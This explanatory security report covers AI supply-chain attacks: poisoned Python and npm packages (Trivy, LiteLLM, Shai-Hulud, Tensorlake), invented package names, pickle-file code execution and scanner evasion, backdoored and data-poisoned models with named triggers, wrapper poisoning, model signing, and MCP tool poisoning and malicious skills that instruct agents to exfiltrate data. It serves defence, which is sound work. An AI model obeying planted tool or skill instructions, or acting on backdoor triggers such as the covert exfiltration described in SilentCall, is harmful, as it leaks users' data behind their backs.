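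Mailbox access therefore raises the rank of every supplier that can influence the model. If the shop limits the tool's credential to reading one folder and saving draft replies, the model, the courier tool and the dataset all become less dangerous, and the shop doesn't have to replace any of them.

The ranking leaves out how likely each supplier is to turn hostile, because a small company has little basis for estimating that. It can, however, check its own settings to find out what each supplier can reach. A full inventory would include more than these five suppliers. ASD's ACSC advises giving priority to suppliers responsible for critical security functions, which would include the sign-in service. The hosting company would also be on the list, probably above the gateway, because it can read the settings of every program it runs, as the breach at Zeabur showed.

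Finally, the packages inside the gateway rank as high as the gateway itself, because Python packages in the same program can generally read the same memory, files and environment variables. A small package four levels down the dependency tree, which nobody at the shop has heard of, can take the same provider keys as the gateway.

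## Attacks through software packages and build tools

Any package installed in a gateway can steal the gateway's keys, so an attacker needs to get only one malicious package installed there. The most direct method is to steal a publisher's account or token and release a malicious version of a widely used package. Anyone who installs the latest version then gets malware from a package they trust. However, most malware on PyPI comes in newly created packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

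An attacker who publishes a malicious package needs a name that people will install. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name one or two letters away from a popular one and waits for someone to mistype it. In dependency confusion, the attacker learns the name of a package that a company uses only internally and registers that name publicly, and the company's installer may fetch the public package instead. Some registries also let a stranger take over the name of a package its owner has deleted, while old instructions still send people to it. Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can then create packages with those names.

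Attackers can also tamper with a tool that runs only during the build, often on the machine that holds the publishing tokens. A worm spreads by stealing the publishing token of someone who installed a malicious package and using it to release malicious versions of that person's own packages.

### Code that runs before anyone uses the package

An installed package can do harm even if no program ever uses it. On npm, a package can include a script that runs automatically during installation. Legitimate packages use these scripts for tasks such as compiling part of the package for the user's machine. The script has the same permissions as the person or pipeline installing the package, so it can read any key that they can.

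Python's startup hooks, which the October LiteLLM malware used, give an attacker another chance to run code after a package is installed. The hooks are small files with names ending in .pth that mainly tell Python where to look for packages. Each time Python starts, it also executes any line in them that begins with "import". A team can tell npm to skip installation scripts, although this breaks some packages that need them. However, SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that skipping scripts does nothing against a .pth file.

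### Names that coding models invent

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. The researchers gave 16 models two sets of programming tasks, one from Stack Overflow and one that a model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the answers and by asking each model which packages the task and its code required, then compared the names with lists from PyPI and npm. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the names and open models 21.7%.

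An attacker needs a package name that the model will invent again for somebody else. To test how often names recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find names that recur reliably by running the same prompt repeatedly.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In 199,840 answers, the models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned. The one open-weight model, from DeepSeek, was within that range, so the old gap between commercial and open models has closed among leading models. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements rather than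 asking the models for a list. He also left out agents that can look packages up, which might make fewer such mistakes.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several providers. Only 25 of 2,282 invented names were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. He detected no effect on registrations, but his test could have detected only a large one. More worryingly, the models still recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware.

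Small models that people run on their own computers do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models, some of them very small, which invented 24.7% of Python package names. Letting the models retrieve relevant information first reduced this to 11.5%. Checking that a recommended package exists is not enough, because attackers publish packages under the invented names. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half the names invented by small local models were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. A better check covers the package's age, its publisher and whether the project's own documentation uses that name, and takes a few minutes for each new dependency.

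### March 2026: from Trivy to LiteLLM

Attackers first reached LiteLLM through Trivy, Aqua Security's scanner. In late February 2026, someone exploited a mistake in Trivy's pipeline settings on GitHub and stole a powerful token. SOCRadar attributes this theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and the later attacks to a criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua describes the theft and the later attacks as the work of one attacker.

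Aqua rotated its credentials on 1 March, but the rotation took a few days and did not revoke all the old ones at once. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) explains that an attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new secrets. It is safer to revoke every old credential before issuing replacements, even though the pipeline stops working in between.

The attacker returned on 19 March. Pipelines on GitHub usually refer to an outside tool by a version tag, a label that the tool's owner can move from one piece of code to another. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags on the tool that runs Trivy in pipelines. Some of these tags were years old, so companies that had used the same version for years received malicious code without updating anything. The attacker also copied the author, date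 and description of each original change, so the history looked normal at a glance.

The malware collected secrets from files and from the memory of the program running the build. It then ran the real scan, so users got the results they expected. The attacker also published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4. Aqua removed that version after just over three hours, but some of the moved tags remained dangerous for about twelve hours. On 22 March the attacker regained access and put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub.

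LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version. LiteLLM gives two more causes: all the steps of its pipeline shared one environment, which held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries. Trivy, which only needed to read the code, could therefore also read the token for releasing it.

With that token, the attacker could bypass the pipeline and upload packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, with malware in the gateway's code that ran when a program loaded that code. Version 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later and included a .pth file that ran the malware whenever Python started.

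The malware was discovered because a bug made it keep launching copies of itself until machines ran out of memory. Trend Micro describes engineers tracing the crashes back to LiteLLM. Without the bug, the attack would probably have lasted longer.

Accounts differ on how long the compromised LiteLLM package was available on PyPI. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an outside count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI reports two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. Anyone checking old logs should use the widest window, and LiteLLM advises checking until 16:00 UTC that day. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected because its build specified exact package versions.

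### The archive that surfaced in August

On 12 August the security company Hudson Rock described a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the campaign. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) counts 433,909 files, including 118,829 captures from build machines that Hudson Rock linked to 2,488 corporate domains. They contain cloud keys, passwords and keys to AI providers. The company attributed the archive to the LiteLLM releases.

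The timestamps suggest that the thefts began with Trivy instead. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 95% of them appeared before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM packages came out. The earliest record is from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 22 minutes after the attacker moved Trivy's tags. Searching logs only from 24 March onwards, as Hudson Rock advises, would therefore miss the start of most of these thefts. A company that used Trivy should search from 19 March, even if it has never installed LiteLLM.

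An organisation's presence in the archive shows that attackers captured its data, but does not confirm a break-in. Its absence is even weaker evidence that it was unaffected. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) notes that many captures contain working secrets but no email address or server name to identify their owner, so nobody can warn the companies affected. Those companies have to work out from their own inventories which credentials their build machines held in March.

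### Shai-Hulud and the Tensorlake release

TeamPCP used npm tokens stolen through Trivy to start a worm, which published malicious versions of every package those tokens could reach (Likhith, 2026). Shai-Hulud, a larger family of worms, has spread through npm in the same way since September 2025. In April 2026 it hit packages for SAP's business software. StepSecurity found an identical loader in four of them, which suggests that the worm was spreading by itself.

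Somebody released the worm's code publicly after a wave of attacks in May reached packages from the AI company Mistral, according to Akamai (2026). Later attacks may therefore come from other groups. In August a new variant got into hundreds of npm packages, and in October one reached Tensorlake, a cloud service that provides isolated environments for running AI agents and the code they write.

Attackers compromised the npm package that Tensorlake's customers install to connect to its service. The package has about 12,000 downloads a week. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that the first malicious change entered the project's main branch on 7 October under a maintainer's name. A day later, the project's own release process published version 0.5.144. Researchers detected it about 11 minutes later, according to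 Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), and npm removed it.

Tensorlake's isolation didn't protect customers, because the malware ran on their own laptops or build machines during installation. It stole tokens for npm, GitHub and cloud services, as well as the settings files of AI coding tools such as Claude and Cursor. It also added settings to the victim's projects so that, even after the package was uninstalled, the malware would run again when somebody opened one in Claude Code or the editor VS Code.

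The malware also made it risky to revoke a stolen token, which is the usual response to a theft. A background program repeatedly checked whether the token still worked on GitHub. If the victim revoked it, the program could run code from the attacker, probably to wipe the user's home directory, as earlier versions had done. The 11-minute detection doesn't protect someone who had already installed the package and then revokes the token.

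Marinho's *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (2026) warned about this in August, when the worm was spreading through two popular packages, keyv and cacheable. On a laptop with files that matter, the owner should first shut the machine down or stop the background program, then revoke the token from a different computer. This should take minutes, because the thief can use the token in the meantime. On a temporary build machine, which holds nothing worth saving except evidence, the owner can revoke the token immediately. Waiting for the program to stop by itself is a bad idea, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) reports that the May version did so after 24 hours.

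### Pinned versions and hashes

Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version the installer should use. Pinning by hash is stricter, because the installer then rejects any file whose contents have changed. The table compares these precautions with two others and assumes that the customer had chosen a clean version before the attack.

| Precaution | Trivy's moved tags | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Tensorlake 0.5.144 |
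|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | No protection | Protected | Protected |
| Pinned hash | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Three-day wait for new releases | No protection | Protected | Protected |
| npm installation scripts switched off | No protection | No protection | Protected |

For Python and npm, a team records the versions and hashes of its packages and all their dependencies in a lock file. PyPI warns that pip freeze, which many people use for this, records versions without hashes. For tools in a GitHub pipeline, the team can specify the full commit hash, which an attacker can't point at different code as they did with Trivy's tags.

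Pinned packages get no fixes until somebody updates the pins, so a team that never does this will keep running versions with known flaws. Programs such as Dependabot and Renovate can propose the updates, but a person still has to decide whether to accept each one, perhaps dozens of times a month.

Two packages that require different exact versions of LiteLLM cannot be installed together, so package authors usually accept a range of versions. This may partly explain why, according to figures Willison cites, 88% of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had no restriction that would have kept out the bad versions. The team that builds the final application has to pin exact versions, since only that team knows which packages will be installed together.

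### Waiting before installing new releases

Pinning a dependency doesn't protect users who update the pin while a malicious release is available, because the lock file then records the malware's hash. A waiting period, or dependency cooldown, makes the installer ignore recent releases, such as those less than three days old. The setting is called exclude-newer in uv, a popular Python installer, and uploaded-prior-to in pip. PyPI expected the pip setting to accept a relative period, such as three days, starting with version 26.1.

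Three days would have been more than enough in these cases. PyPI quarantined the March LiteLLM packages within hours, and it took three hours and 42 minutes to quarantine telnyx, another package that attackers poisoned with stolen credentials that month. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took whichever version was latest.

If everyone waited before installing new packages, malware that is usually discovered by its victims could go unnoticed for longer. In March, users whose machines crashed found the bad LiteLLM versions, and a universal wait would have delayed that discovery. Researchers who examine new packages don't need to wait for victims, and they caught the Tensorlake malware in minutes. Delayed discovery will be less of a problem if such scanning keeps improving, but a patient attacker could still write malware that does nothing suspicious for the first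 week.

### When a security patch can't wait

Suppose the online shop's gateway has a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read its keys, and a fix came out an hour ago. Waiting three days would leave the shop open to an attack that criminals now know about. Installing the fix at once carries a small risk that the release is malicious. The shop should usually install the fix at once if the flaw is serious and outsiders can reach it. If the flaw is in a feature that the shop doesn't use, or can switch off for three days, it should wait.

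Dependabot and Renovate skip the waiting period for security updates by default. This is sensible, but an attacker who controls a maintainer's account can describe any release as an urgent security fix to try to avoid the wait. The exception should depend on a vulnerability report that somebody outside the project has reviewed, not on the release notes alone.

A person can also set the wait to zero for a single installation in pip or uv. The exception should name one package and one version, with a lock file fixing all other versions. Otherwise the same command may install new releases of the package's dependencies. It is also worth installing the fix first on a machine without secrets and comparing the package with its published source. That comparison would have exposed the October LiteLLM release, which had three extra files. Tensorlake's malicious code was in the source as well, so somebody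 would have had to read the changes to find it.

All this takes perhaps an hour of a programmer's time. Urgent patches are frequent enough to plan for, so they need a written routine and a named person to decide. A team that uses break-glass access for every urgent patch will soon stop noticing the alarms it triggers.

### Builds with less to steal

Pinning and waiting reduce the chance that a bad package gets in. The damage it does afterwards depends on what it can reach. After March, LiteLLM split its pipeline into separate environments for security scans, publishing and two kinds of tests. A poisoned scanner in its own environment can still read the source code, but not the publishing token. This separation makes the pipeline more complicated, and often slower because each environment has to be set up from scratch. The publishing step also relies on the files from the earlier steps being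 safe.

Many secrets don't need to be in the build. Tests that call a language model can use a separate key with a low spending limit, which limits the charges if the key is stolen. PyPI recommends replacing permanent publishing tokens with short-lived ones that the pipeline obtains for each release. Malware inside the pipeline can still use a short-lived token immediately, as it did in the May campaign.

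Hudson Rock also recommends strict limits on the addresses that build machines can contact. These would block a connection to an unknown server, but somebody has to maintain the list of permitted addresses, and most builds need GitHub to be on it. If the malware in Trivy's pipeline tool couldn't reach the attacker's server, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the stolen secrets there. According to Aqua, this worked only if the malware found a person's GitHub token, because the temporary token that GitHub gives each build can't create repositories. A team can close that route by keeping personal tokens out of its pipeline.

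## Attacks through training data, model weights and model files

The open-weight model on the online shop's server came from Hugging Face as a folder of files. The largest files hold the weights. Smaller ones hold settings, a template for turning a customer's question into a prompt, and sometimes Python code. When people call such a model "poisoned", they may mean any of three problems:

- A model file runs malicious code when a program loads it.
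- The weights carry a hidden behaviour, which the model learned in training.
- The weights are sound, but somebody has altered the wrapper, the code and settings around them.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malicious code in a model file as ordinary malware, which security scanners can look for. A malware scanner can't find a behaviour hidden in the weights, because the behaviour exists only as numbers. An altered wrapper is also code, but few people check it.

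### Files that run code when they load

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. Python has to call functions to rebuild some complex objects, so a pickle file contains instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file. These instructions can call almost any function on the machine and supply its inputs. If an attacker adds a call to a function that runs system commands, Python makes that call during loading, before anyone uses the model. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) traces the format's dominance in AI to 2018, when PyTorch, one of the main programming libraries for AI, adopted it for saving models.

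A safetensors file leaves out the instructions. It has a short header that lists the name, size and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers, so loading it only means reading numbers into memory. The format doesn't protect against hidden behaviour, which is stored in the numbers and survives a change of format. It also doesn't protect against any Python files in the same folder, which Hugging Face's Transformers library will run if the programmer turns on an option called trust_remote_code.

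PyTorch has also made pickle files safer to load. Since version 2.6, its loader has accepted only weights and a few simple kinds of data by default. Programs can switch this protection off, and NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit does so to keep its models usable.

### What scanners catch and miss

A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them. Some scanners use a denylist of dangerous functions, which misses any dangerous function that nobody has listed. Others use an allowlist of safe functions and reject everything else, which blocks many harmless models. One of the more careful allowlist tools still has a false-alarm rate of 20.2%. Hugging Face combines the two lists and shows users any function on neither, leaving them to judge whether it is safe. Liu and colleagues expect people to stop reading these notices after seeing enough of them about harmless functions.

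Liu and colleagues tested the open-source scanners PickleScan and ModelScan and two services that check files on Hugging Face. They found 22 ways that five common AI libraries can load a pickle file, for example after unpacking an archive. In each case they hid a malicious command that all four scanners would normally recognise. All four missed it in 19 cases because they never reached the pickle file inside. The researchers also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error on a file that the AI library would still load, and seven of these worked against all four scanners. A company should therefore reject any file that its scanner can't finish reading.

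They then collected 133 functions from Python and popular packages that look harmless but can pass an attacker's input to a dangerous function. The best scanner missed 89% of them and the others missed nearly all. The researchers deliberately looked for functions that weren't on the denylists, so 89% is not the share of real malware that scanners miss. The result does show that an attacker whose first choice is blocked has many alternatives. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote working attacks for 104 of the functions, so finding new ones no longer takes much skilled labour.

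Suppliers have since closed some of these gaps. Protect AI updated its scanner, the best of the four, and the Keras developers fixed one of the loading routes. NVIDIA fixed one route in NeMo but put off fixing another for a year, saying that a fix would make the software unusable.

A scanner's warning is a good reason to reject a file, but a clean result is weak evidence that the file is safe. The shop should accept only safetensors files where it can. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the shop can convert it on a temporary machine with no secrets or network connection, then keep the converted file and delete the machine.

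### How flagged models spread

Many developers use models despite public warnings about them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public GitHub code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories. Developers had also fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones, and 657 of the flagged models appeared in Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

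One flagged model, a small text classifier named lxyuan/distilbert-student, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces, and people had fine-tuned it into 24 other models. Only four of those 24 had moved to safetensors.

These figures measure exposure, and the number of actual attacks may be far smaller. The model that appeared most often in the code was one that Hugging Face uses for testing, and some of the repositories may contain code that nobody runs.

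Nguyen and colleagues therefore looked more closely at 1,156 Python files and found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that left it open to that model's particular flaw. In 261 of them, the programmer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. Some of these are probably safe in practice, because PyTorch 2.6 and later apply the safeguard by default. More worrying, none of the common patterns in the code checked the model's hash or origin. Hugging Face recommends naming the exact commit of the model to download, which protects against later changes just as pinning a package's hash does.

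### Altered wrappers around sound weights

A wrapper assembles the prompt before the model receives it and formats the answer afterwards, using settings from a separate text file. Developers often copy both files from example projects. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) showed how an attacker could split a malicious change between the two. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the settings file contains two codes, one computed from the marker and one from the wrapper. Each time the program runs, the wrapper recomputes both codes and alters the model's answer if they match the ones in the settings file. Someone who inspects either file alone finds no readable trigger.

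The researchers tried this on 15 models with harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the answer. Some were hosted by their providers, but this gave no protection because the wrapper runs on the customer's side. The double check worked correctly in every configuration. On the five models in the main test, the change was visible in 91% to 100% of answers, and in 68% to 82% after the researchers applied defences. Scores on most standard tests barely changed. On one sentiment test, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.8%, so a customer who measured only quality would probably notice nothing.

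The figures for the defences are hard to interpret because the change was less visible even when the only defence was a signature on the weights, which can't affect a wrapper. The attack also needs a secret key that isn't in the published files, so the attacker has to get that key into the victim's settings. If the wrapper is an ordinary Python program, an attacker who can alter it has simpler and more harmful options, such as copying every customer's question to another server.

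Still, Arif and colleagues describe a real weakness, because companies that verify a model's weights often don't verify the text files that come with them. The shop should review a downloaded wrapper like any other code and record its hash.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoored model works normally until a trigger appears in its input, then does what the attacker trained it to do. In a simple example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in some of its training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the target response agrees with the user. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the question starts with that phrase. A tester would have to guess the phrase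 to discover this.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to Geigel, who in 2013 hid a malicious program in a neural network's weights. The best-known early example is BadNets, by Gu and colleagues. They trained a system to read road signs, and it recognised ordinary stop signs correctly but reported a speed limit if the stop sign had a small sticker on it. Gu's team was already thinking about supply chains in which one party trains a model and another uses it.

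A trigger can also be a date rather than a phrase. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that makes an extra tool call when the system date falls in 2026. The call sends data to the attacker, while the user sees the same answer as before. Testing the agent in 2025 would not have revealed this behavior.

Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model can give it a backdoor, and so can an intruder with access to a laboratory's own weights. An outsider without that access can still try to poison the training data by planting documents that the developer later uses.

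### The 250-document experiment

Developers take much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

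The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. They normally used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so larger models received more data. (A token here is a word or part of a word, not a credential.) They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this data. Each consisted of some ordinary text, a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every set-up three times, which made 72 models.

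The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so these documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data, or roughly one token in 620,000. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0000028%, or about one token in 36 million. The experiment used far less training data than that, so it is uncertain whether 250 documents would still be enough.

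In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the dataset. In one test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This result is more relevant to the shop, which fine-tuned its model on a stranger's dataset. Adding many clean conversations of its own would not reliably stop any poison in that dataset from working.

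The main experiment has two important limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour that mostly makes the model useless, whereas an attacker would usually want something more specific. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

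### What later experiments found

An attacker also has to get the documents into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances of doing this through comments on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced comments in copies of these pages with their own text and ran the copies through the usual processing. The new text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the quality filters.

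Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 web pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Software could post that many comments, but the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, so moderators and spam filters would raise the number of pages needed.

An attack's success also depends on what the comments say, because some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted. The attack used in the 250-document experiment may therefore be easier to block than a comment that praises one company over another.

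In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour and tested whether it survived later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the name of a particular company, and the behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. For 92.7% of test requests, the largest model did this at least once in 32 attempts. It scored about the same as a clean model on ordinary tests.

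The most effective poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose, such as a technical note, that the path calls for the command. Documents that showed an agent giving the command were much less effective, at 3.2%. This is a problem for filtering, because a plain statement in a technical note is harder to spot than a sample conversation with an agent.

The number of documents an attacker needs probably depends heavily on the behaviour and the trigger. These results don't support the popular claim that 250 documents can make a model do anything. In this experiment, a poison rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the agent gave the malicious command for only 1.4% of requests, and Hu and colleagues trained one model at that level.

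The two later studies also found opposite effects of model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models were more vulnerable, with the attack's success rate rising from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison could make a model prefer one brand to another. After further training on clean data, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Both results could be right, because the studies tested very different behaviours. Neither study tested a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

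### What detection can do in 2026

In 2019, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, launched a programme on finding backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but becomes much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's tests, but it needs far more computing power, and a language model accepts so many inputs that a full search is impractical.

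Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, narrows the search by exploiting poisoned models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. If a tester enters only the special markers that normally begin a chat, the model may reproduce parts of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and looks for ones that dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

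According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The scanner also needs the model's files, so the shop couldn't use it on a hosted model.

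Khilar's method finds triggers without running the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions, then looks for a token that the suspect model has become unusually sensitive to. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top candidate was part of the real trigger. But when Khilar trained backdoored models to evade this test, the method failed every time and the backdoors still worked perfectly. Khilar also cites proofs that some backdoors are undetectable in practice even with full access to the weights. Those proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, so they may not apply to one who can only plant training data.

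Other tools help once an investigator has a lead. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that patterns inside two models separated prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that suggests prompts similar to an unknown trigger. For one model, whose trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, it suggested phrases about deployment. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have helped an investigator narrow the search.

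Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Specialised training has reduced them in some experiments, but Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean, so if the shop finds a backdoor, it should replace the model.

Since a scan can miss a backdoor, the shop also has to limit what a hostile model could do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, giving the agent few permissions and requiring a person to confirm risky actions. These measures work whatever the trigger is, as long as the harmful behaviour is an action somebody can recognise. They offer little protection against a model that gives subtly wrong answers.

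### What a model signature proves

Model signing applies code signing to a model. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. Before loading the model, the customer's software computes the hashes again and checks the signature.

As with other software, a valid signature proves only which key or account signed the files and that they haven't changed since. The model may still have a backdoor or have been trained on poisoned data, because a laboratory that unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would still sign the finished model. A signature also doesn't prove that the publisher meant to release the files, as the signed LiteLLM malware of October 2026 showed.

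A signature's protection depends on which files it covers. Arif and colleagues found that a signature on the weights alone doesn't stop an altered wrapper, but one that also covers the wrapper and settings does. The results in the table depend on the customer checking the signature and knowing who should have signed.

| What happened | Signature on the weights only | Signature on every file |
|---|---|---|
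| A stranger changed the weights after release | Detected | Detected |
| A stranger changed the wrapper or settings after release | Missed | Detected |
| A stranger altered the weights and signed them with another key | Detected | Detected |
| An attacker poisoned the training data | Missed | Missed |
| An attacker took over the publisher's release pipeline | Missed | Missed |

If the customer's software accepts a valid signature from anyone, the stranger who signs with another key also succeeds. The software must therefore check for the expected publisher's exact name or key, which the shop should get from somewhere other than the download page.

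Fine-tuning a model or converting it to another format or a smaller version changes its files, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. The shop should check that signature before making any of these changes, then sign its own version and record the hashes of the original model and the fine-tuning dataset. If researchers later find poison in that dataset, the shop can use the record to identify which models to replace.

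## Attacks through agent tools, outside services and hardware

The online shop can't hash or scan its courier tool because the tool runs on the courier's computers. It can check the mailbox tool's files, but a signature can't show whether a sentence in the tool's description would mislead the model. Checking files addresses only part of the risk from a tool, and none of the risk from an outside company that holds the shop's tokens.

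### What a tool brings with it

An MCP server is a program that provides one or more tools to a model. It supplies a name, a description and a list of inputs for each tool, and the agent's software copies these into the model's prompt. When the model calls a tool, the software sends the request to the server and copies the reply into the prompt too.

A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and often a few scripts. The agent first sees only the skill's name and a short description, then loads the rest if it seems to fit the task. The scripts run on the user's machine with the user's permissions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called math-calculator. It was described as an arithmetic tool, but its script opened a connection that let an attacker run commands on the user's machine.

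Installing a skill brings in a stranger's code and text, and the model may obey the text. An instruction to "back up" a settings folder to a web address may be enough to steal it, because the agent can already read files and use the network. The security company Ox Security found that none of the flagged skills ran code during installation, but 44% of them contained instructions to send data out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*.

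Prompt injection is the hiding of instructions in material that a model reads. Most defences separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, so that a command on a web page, for example, counts as suspicious. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) point out in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that this approach fails for agent skills, because a skill consists of instructions and a malicious line looks much like the legitimate ones around it.

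### Tool descriptions that carry instructions

Suppose the courier's tool description explains how to look up a parcel, then adds that the model must include the customer's latest email in every request. The shop's staff never see this text. The model can read email through the mailbox tool, so it may follow the instruction. Security researchers call this kind of attack tool poisoning.

Estimates of how common tool poisoning is differ widely. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found no poisoned descriptions. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports tool poisoning on 47 of the 414 servers it covers, all of which were open to the internet in July 2026.

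The two studies used different methods on different servers. Kraishan searched published code for known patterns, which would miss disguised wording, and he recovered tool descriptions from only about a third of the code repositories. The other study tested running servers, but automated findings need checking. When Kraishan checked 294 of his own scanner's findings on other weaknesses, 44% were false alarms. Obvious poisoning is probably rare in the registry, but neither study shows how common the subtler kind is.

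### Tools that change after approval

A tool's description can change after a customer has read it and approved the tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the software connecting to MCP servers doesn't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 servers in the registry with more than one version had changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. The addresses of 370 servers had moved to a different host. He thinks most of these moves were routine, but a customer's software can't distinguish a new hosting contract from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show changes to the text that the model reads. Kraishan suggests that the software record the server's host and the package's hash when the user first approves the server, and ask for approval again if either changes.

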